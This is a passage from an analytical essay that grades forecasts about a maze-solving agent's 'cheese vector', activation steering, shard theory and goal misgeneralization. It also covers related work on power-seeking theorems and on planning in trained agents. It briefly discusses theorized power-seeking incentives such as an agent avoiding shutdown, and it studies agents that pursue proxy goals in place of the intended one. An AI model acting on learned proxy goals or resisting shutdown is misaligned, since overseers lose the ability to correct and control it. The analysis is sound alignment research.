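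The team's own text supports either "several" or "something weirder". In the March post, the team rejected the idea that the agent had a single goal, and Turner wrote in the comments that they had looked for shards "and (I think) found them", which suggests "several". But the team also believed that the agent had goals besides the cheese and the corner, though they could not list them. They thought that cheese-seeking consisted of smaller circuits, because editing channel 42 had a much more local effect than editing channel 55. An agent with an unknown number of goals, some of them built from parts that respond to different conditions, could reasonably count as "something weirder".

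"Several" is the more natural reading, since the question did not require anyone to name the goals. But A had given "weirder" a 50% probability, mainly because "models are kinda cursed", and nobody had agreed on what a cursed model would look like. The team's private answers might have shown which reading the team intended.

### Ninety-two per cent on a reversed sign

D was the only reader to post credences for the eleven statements about distance. D gave the highest, 92 per cent, to the claim that the mouse chooses cheese more often when the cheese is fewer steps from the top-right square, and 90 per cent to the same claim about straight-line distance.

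The straight-line claim held up. The claim about steps held when Grietzer and Turner fitted that distance alone, but the sign of the effect reversed when they fitted it jointly with other distances. Turner's question included the condition "controlling for the other factors on the list", so the joint model applies, and D was wrong by that standard. The two credences were almost identical, but the straight-line forecast scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 and the forecast about steps scores 2 × 0.92² = 1.69.

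This result is harsh for basically one correct idea, that the mouse is more likely to go to cheese near the corner. The two distances are closely correlated, so the reversed sign is weak evidence that extra steps make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. Leaving the second forecast unscored would be fairer.

D's other forecasts did reasonably well. D gave a 73 per cent chance that the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese has an effect, which the evidence supports. D gave only a 40 per cent chance that this effect arises merely because a longer route offers more chances to go wrong, and the hand-edited mazes later counted against that explanation.

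### The far corners of very large mazes

The free-form forecaster gave a 75 per cent chance that the team would fail to retarget the mouse in very large mazes. Retargeting counted only if the team edited fewer than 10 per cent of activations and the mouse reached the top left or bottom right at least 33 per cent of the time, within the average number of steps it takes to reach cheese in the top-right corner.

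Turner's offhand estimates were 50 per cent for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right. He had not "run the stats", and he gave no maze size or time limit. The estimates seem to refute the first half of the forecast and confirm the second, but he described the 50 per cent as a rate for "locally retargeting", which may mean targets closer than the far corner of a 25×25 maze.

The October measurements favour the forecaster. In a 25×25 maze, the top-left and bottom-right corners are each at least 24 steps from the start. To complete a direct 24-step route 33 per cent of the time, the mouse would need to take each correct step with an average probability of about 0.955. The measured average was below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off the mouse's usual route to the top right, and retargeting worked less well in larger mazes. The mouse can still reach a corner after wrong turns, though the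 time limit restricts this. The top left is also easier to reach in mazes where the usual route passes near it.

The forecast was therefore probably right about the bottom right, but it is unclear whether it was right about the top left. At 75 per cent, it scores 0.125 if true and 1.125 if false, and Turner's estimates are not good enough to determine which score applies.

### The team's own predictions

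The predictive success that the team publicised most was the effect of straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. Mini and colleagues wrote that they "did predict this using shard theory reasoning". Turner's early proposal to test for the effect shows that he thought it worth checking, but without a published credence, readers can't tell how confident he was. D did state a credence, giving 70 per cent to an effect that the team itself came to doubt.

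The team expected the wrong sign for the March model's fourth factor, the distance from the decision square to the training region. They reported this openly and later dropped the factor, so it is a poor test of anyone's foresight. D had assigned only a 40 per cent probability to the statement that matched the team's expectation. The team's more serious mistake was expecting only a cheese goal and a corner goal.

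Turner tried retargeting, the project's most striking result, before recording a forecast for it, so there is none to score. He gave an 80 per cent chance that the cheese-vector technique would work on at least half of the other networks. It did, and his forecast scores 0.08.

### Turner's credences on activation steering

The March post also lists three credences that Turner recorded early in the project, each with two updates. They concern algebraic value editing, his name at the time for adding or subtracting activation vectors, which researchers now usually call activation steering.

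| Claim | Early in project | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on Atari agents | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as an earlier, more elaborate edit to a game-playing agent | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or modify a language model's values without retraining | 60% | 35% | 65% |

The credences fell after several other vectors failed to work on the maze agent, and after Turner realized that the object in the earlier edit moves around the agent's field of view. They rose again after results that the post did not include. The sequence does not directly test the first claim. The closest later evidence comes from the Heist network, where vectors made the same way gave poor control.

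Turner later claimed credit for the third forecast. In May 2024 Anthropic put a modified language model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how researchers found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into conversations on almost any subject. Turner then commented under the March post that he had been "extremely prescient", because he had given a 60 per cent chance to the technique being "a big deal" for language models after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes.

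He deserves some of this credit. His own group had steered the language model GPT-2-XL with an activation vector by May 2023, and the idea spread widely afterwards. But the recorded claim was narrower than "a big deal", and according to the post, working "well or deeply or reliably" was "another question entirely". A credence of 60 per cent is also only a little above even odds. If the claim is true, it scores 0.32, compared with 0.50 for an even bet and 0.85 for the 35 per cent he held a week before publication.

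He also wrote that he made the forecast "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors". But the March post cites earlier work by Subramani and colleagues that used differences between steering vectors to change the style of sentences. Turner may have meant vectors made by his own method, but the general idea was not new.

The third claim is true on a lenient reading, because researchers can clearly change a language model's behaviour by editing its activations. In 2026 researchers were still building steering vectors from differences between activations, in one case to check explanations of what Claude Opus 4.6 was computing. It is less clear whether such edits can dependably change a model's values. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats better control of models through their internal mechanisms as a goal that still needs research.

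## Which view of trained agents the results favoured

A result favours one view over another only if the two gave it different probabilities beforehand. For views V₁ and V₂ and a result E, the rule is

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | V₁) / P(E | V₂)

If both views made the result equally likely, the last term is 1 and the odds do not move, however striking the result.

Readers A to D had already given a single objective a probability of 10 per cent or less. Suppose the mouse's mixed behaviour had a probability of 0.1 if the agent has a single objective and 0.8 on either of the other answers. C's credences of 10 per cent for a single objective, 60 for "several goals" and 30 for "something weirder" would then become about 1, 66 and 33, with "several goals" still exactly twice as likely as "something weirder". F's credence in a single objective would fall from 80 per cent to 33. The finding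 should therefore have changed F's mind a good deal and the others' very little, and it gave nobody a reason to prefer shard theory to the remaining alternatives.

### Whether training selects for reward

In the comments under the March post, Turner drew a stronger conclusion, writing that the maze agent's behaviour "falsifies the extremely confident versions" of the view that training selects very hard for reward-maximizing goals. People often describe reinforcement learning as selecting policies for high reward, with inductive biases (the leanings of an architecture and training method towards some solutions) only breaking ties among the best scorers. If that were right, he argued, an agent trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 region should always go to the cheese. But the maze agent was drawn to the corner even though going there often earned it nothing in training, whereas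 the network whose cheese always lay in the corner square earned full reward there. Turner inferred that the maze agent had learned several goals, some of which would not maximize training reward on their own.

Another commenter replied, "Does anyone do this?" If reward strictly came first, training would nearly always favour a network that memorized its training data, and the commenter had never really seen anyone predict that. The objection is fair, but Langosco and colleagues give Turner a little support, because they found it "somewhat surprising" that their agents kept heading for the corner after it became an imperfect guide to the cheese. Researchers close to the problem had apparently expected reward to have a stricter effect, though not as strict as in the position Turner attacked.

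A bigger problem with Turner's argument is that training may have selected for reward as strongly as anyone supposed. The agent reached the cheese in almost every training maze, so its policy as a whole earned nearly all the available reward. Turner's evidence concerns the goals inside that policy, and even a single goal, such as "reach cheese that lies near the top right", can fit the training record while ignoring distant cheese. That particular goal doesn't match the agent's behaviour, though, because the agent sometimes goes to cheese far from the corner.

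### A goal drawn at random

Turner also used the maze results to argue against Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. It extends earlier theorems, including Turner's own, on how most reward functions give an agent incentives to seek power, for instance by avoiding shutdown. To apply these theorems to trained agents, Krakovna and Kramar assumed that an agent learns a goal, modelled as a reward function that the agent's behaviour in training optimises. They called the set of all such functions the training-compatible goal set, and assumed that training picks one of them uniformly at random.

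Turner objected that this assumption gives almost no probability to what the mouse did. Reward functions in the set have to match the training reward only in the training mazes, so one of them rewards only the bottom-left square in every other maze. If the learned goal were a random open square in each new maze, and each maze had 100 open squares, the goal would be the cheese or the corner 2 per cent of the time, and in three mazes in a row about eight times in a million. Turner argued instead that an agent develops motivations tied to "obvious correlates of its historical reinforcement signals", which makes the cheese and the corner the likely destinations. He said he had registered such a prediction before seeing how the agent generalized, but the team never published it.

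Turner's hypothesis does much better than the random draw, but the random draw is a weak alternative. Langosco and colleagues had argued that agents tend to learn proxies that correlate with reward in training and are easier to learn than the intended goal. A single-goal theory that includes this tendency also predicts that the mouse will head for the corner. The random draw does badly because it leaves out inductive bias, and it would do just as badly if it drew several goals.

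One of the paper's authors agreed that the training-compatible set does not predict how a network will generalize. The paper claimed that power-seeking is predictable even when the particular goal is not. Turner accepted that he had confused the two adjectives in the title. "Probable" concerns whether trained systems will have such goals, and "predictive" concerns what would follow if they did. He still objected to "probable", arguing that the maze results made the paper's assumptions less likely and so weakened this route to power-seeking, although he thought power-seeking reasonably likely overall.

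A commenter named Daniel argued that a policy can act optimally for some reward function without representing that function internally, just as an object's momentum is conserved whatever number someone writes on it. Turner replied that anyone can fit a reward function to behaviour afterwards, and that he was asking which hypothesis had predicted the behaviour. The author then offered to weaken the assumption about internal representations to cover implicit representations of desired features, and thought this would include Turner's cheese circuits. With that change, the maze results count much less against the paper's talk of learned goals, though they still count against the random draw.

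The author also complained that Turner used "motivations" without defining it, and that nothing he had written ruled out treating shards as subagents with their own utility functions. Turner answered that the hypothesis was informal but its predictions could still be graded. That is true of predictions about where the mouse goes, but not of predictions about the number of goals, which depends on what counts as a goal.

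### Belief, motivation or a faulty signal

Mini and colleagues called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation. Turner defended the word against the commenter who thought the channel was only a belief about the cheese. He used "motivation" to mean the whole chain of computation that draws the mouse to a place, and he added that any motivation must eventually reduce to steps that do not look like motivation.

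The commenter accepted this but thought the distinction still mattered for control. They argued that if an agent makes complicated enough plans, editing its values might reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, such as petting every cat in its surroundings, but editing its beliefs would not. Turner agreed, and said that control by retargeting was not his main interest.

Retargeting does little to distinguish the theories, because an agent with the single goal of reaching cheese would also need a record of the cheese's position and would follow that record if someone changed it. Grietzer gave a better reason for talking about motivation. Several channels record the cheese's position, but they seem to start computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which one uniform cheese goal would not obviously need. This evidence was weak, though, because the team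 did not yet understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a July 2023 study of the last convolutional layer, proposes that the misgeneralization may instead come from direction channels that stop working properly in unfamiliar mazes. The mouse might then have no corner goal, only signals for "the way to the cheese" that indicate the wrong direction outside training. The top-right vector counts somewhat against this, since it strengthened the pull of the corner separately from the pull of the cheese.

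### One utility function for both effects

Perhaps the mouse is maximizing a single quantity that depends on several features of the maze. Grietzer and Turner considered an agent that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounts both by the number of steps. They rejected it because straight-line distance also seemed to matter, and discounting by steps does not depend on that distance. They described a less obvious function that might work. With this function, the agent gains some value every turn, more when it is closer to the top right, and a fixed bonus for standing on the cheese. It discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.

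An example that leaves out the discounting shows how this could produce both of the well-supported effects. Suppose a turn spent at distance d from the corner is worth 10/(10 + d), so a turn at the corner is worth 1, and the cheese is worth 1.7.

| Cheese | Extra turns, there and back | Value of each turn | Cost of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps off the route, about 2 squares from the corner | 8 | 0.83 | 1.33 | Take it |
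| 2 steps off the route, about 10 squares from the corner | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Refuse it |

The real mouse made the same choices in the team's two detour mazes, so behaviour that depends on the situation does not by itself rule out a single objective.

It is easy to find numbers that fit two mazes. The function also doesn't explain the dead ends well, because an agent that planned well with it would not stop far short of a corner it could reach. Grietzer and Turner doubted that functions of this kind would survive detailed testing but thought they deserved "a fair shot". They also weakly suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which a fixed utility function would not allow. One test would be to look for mazes where the most probable moves take the mouse towards the cheese and then, before it arrives, back towards the corner. They put the question off until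 they understood the network better, and the sequence ended with that post.

### Whether a stronger learner would just find the cheese

Another commenter thought the network was too weak to show much about smarter agents, and predicted that as performance improves, describing the agent as a cheese-finder becomes simpler and more accurate than describing it as a set of shards. In reply, the team conceded that deep convolutional networks are badly suited to explicit search, but said this one was strong at its task. They also distinguished choosing actions by their expected consequences, which an agent made of shards can do, from running a search for one fixed objective.

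The commenter and the team's respondent discussed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a model of the environment alongside its policy. The commenter would bet at even odds that a medium or larger version, trained on the same task, would reach the cheese in over 90 per cent of test mazes, and gave about a 20 per cent chance that it would do so in over 99 per cent. The maze agent reached the cheese in 69.1 per cent. The respondent would be "somewhat surprised" by a result over 90 per cent and "very surprised" by one over 99 per cent. The commenter offered a small bounty and noted that the code was available, but nobody seems to have run the experiment.

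The score would have been weak evidence for either view. If "somewhat surprised" means a probability of 25 per cent, a score above 90 per cent would only double the odds that the commenter's view was right, and a lower score would raise the odds on the team's view by half. The respondent also said that neither result would do much to strengthen or weaken the case for shard theory as applied to language models.

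The same commenter predicted that a slight change in training, such as sometimes putting the cheese in the bottom right, would produce a nearly pure cheese-finder. The team's respondent thought many slight changes would probably not do this, because even the agent trained with a 15×15 cheese region sometimes went to the top-right corner, but that scattering the cheese over 25 squares throughout the maze had a good chance of producing an agent closer to a pure cheese-finder.

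Evidence from related tasks supports the commenter's view that small changes can have large effects. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains in theory why rare cases matter. Suppose the best possible return is 1 and the cheese lies away from the corner in one maze in a thousand. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 of average return, so training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum may still produce such an agent. The paper proposes training on mazes where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, is greatest. If the agent ignores the cheese, an adversary that maximizes regret will keep moving the cheese away from the corner. In the paper's experiments, agents trained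 this way misgeneralized less than agents given standard training, though the methods did not always succeed.

If cheese appears all over the maze during training, reward strengthens moves towards cheese and stops favouring moves towards one corner. Shard theory can account for this, so a network that sought only cheese after broader training would be weak evidence against the theory. It would be stronger evidence if a better learning algorithm had produced the network from the original narrow training.

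### A set of heuristics

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who writes on LessWrong, made the more basic criticism that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", because its literal content mostly restates a common assumption among machine learning researchers that neural networks are sets of heuristics. He thought it would be more useful to study how simple heuristics combine into subagents that become more goal-directed at higher levels, an idea he traced to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. He thought shard theory's advocates were so keen to rebut the picture of agents as rational maximizers that they neglected how rational agents emerge from shards.

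Another participant liked shard theory better than the heuristics view but found a similar gap in it. The theory begins with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but it explains little of what happens in between. Turner agreed in March 2024 that the gap was substantial. He had become stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material, and had turned to experiments. But he rejected the comparison with heuristics, which he took to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions. He said shard theory is about how intelligence is built up from smaller parts and how those parts develop in training.

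The maze experiments do little to answer Ngo's objection. A network made of heuristics that reward has strengthened would also be drawn to the top right, turn aside for cheese in some mazes and contain several cheese-tracking channels. Researchers could distinguish shard theory from that account by using it to predict whether the mouse will go to the cheese or the top right in a given maze. The theory did correctly imply that cheese near the old training region would attract the mouse more. But readers C and D made the same prediction, and anyone who expects a network to work best in familiar situations could make it too.

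### Later agents with several goals or plans

The University of Cape Town study of the game Heist applied the maze methods to an agent with several targets. The agent kept to the usual order of keys even without locks, when it could have gone straight to the gem. Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in a game that rewarded only opening chests. When keys were plentiful, their agent usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Both results fit shard theory's claim that a pursuit rewarded in training persists after it stops being useful, and count against the idea that the agents cared only about the final reward.

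The inside of the Heist network looks less like a set of shards. Places the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as it collects each object. When the researcher set the activations in chosen regions to zero, the agent avoided those regions whichever object they contained, and in the main test it always went to the region whose activations were left unchanged. The activations seem to form one shared map of the places left to visit, which would fit a single learned routine as well as it would fit several competing goals.

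Work on Sokoban shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce planning. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a recurrent network solved more levels when given extra computation before its first move, with the benefit levelling off after about six extra steps. The network also outperformed a non-recurrent one more than twice its size. On levels it could solve only with the extra computation, it placed the first three boxes later and the last one sooner, a pattern consistent with forgoing quick gains to avoid getting stuck. Without the extra computation it often moved in circles, and 82 per cent of these cycles disappeared when it was given that computation first.

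Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same type. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. For each square of the board, they trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box from it, and in which direction. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. The decoded plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered the plans inside the network, its behaviour changed accordingly.

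These results weaken any general claim that reinforcement learning produces only reflexes, though Turner had not made that claim. They are much less informative about the maze agent, which has no recurrence. They also leave open how many goals the box-pushing agent has, because the experiments included no test like moving the cheese in the mazes, which could have separated getting boxes onto targets from some proxy for it.

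*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) later studied a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal. Probes recovered a rough internal map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's actions mostly agreed with that map. As with channel 55, an agent could represent the goal's location whether it had one objective or many.

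*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to Turner's question. It studies language models on coding tasks that break down into sub-goals, such as writing a merge sort. Components that the paper calls goal heads encode the next operation several tokens before the model starts to write it, and the model starts each sub-goal once it has completed the previous one. Such a model has several goals that become active in turn, all serving one task, so it could reasonably fit either of the first two answers on Turner's form.
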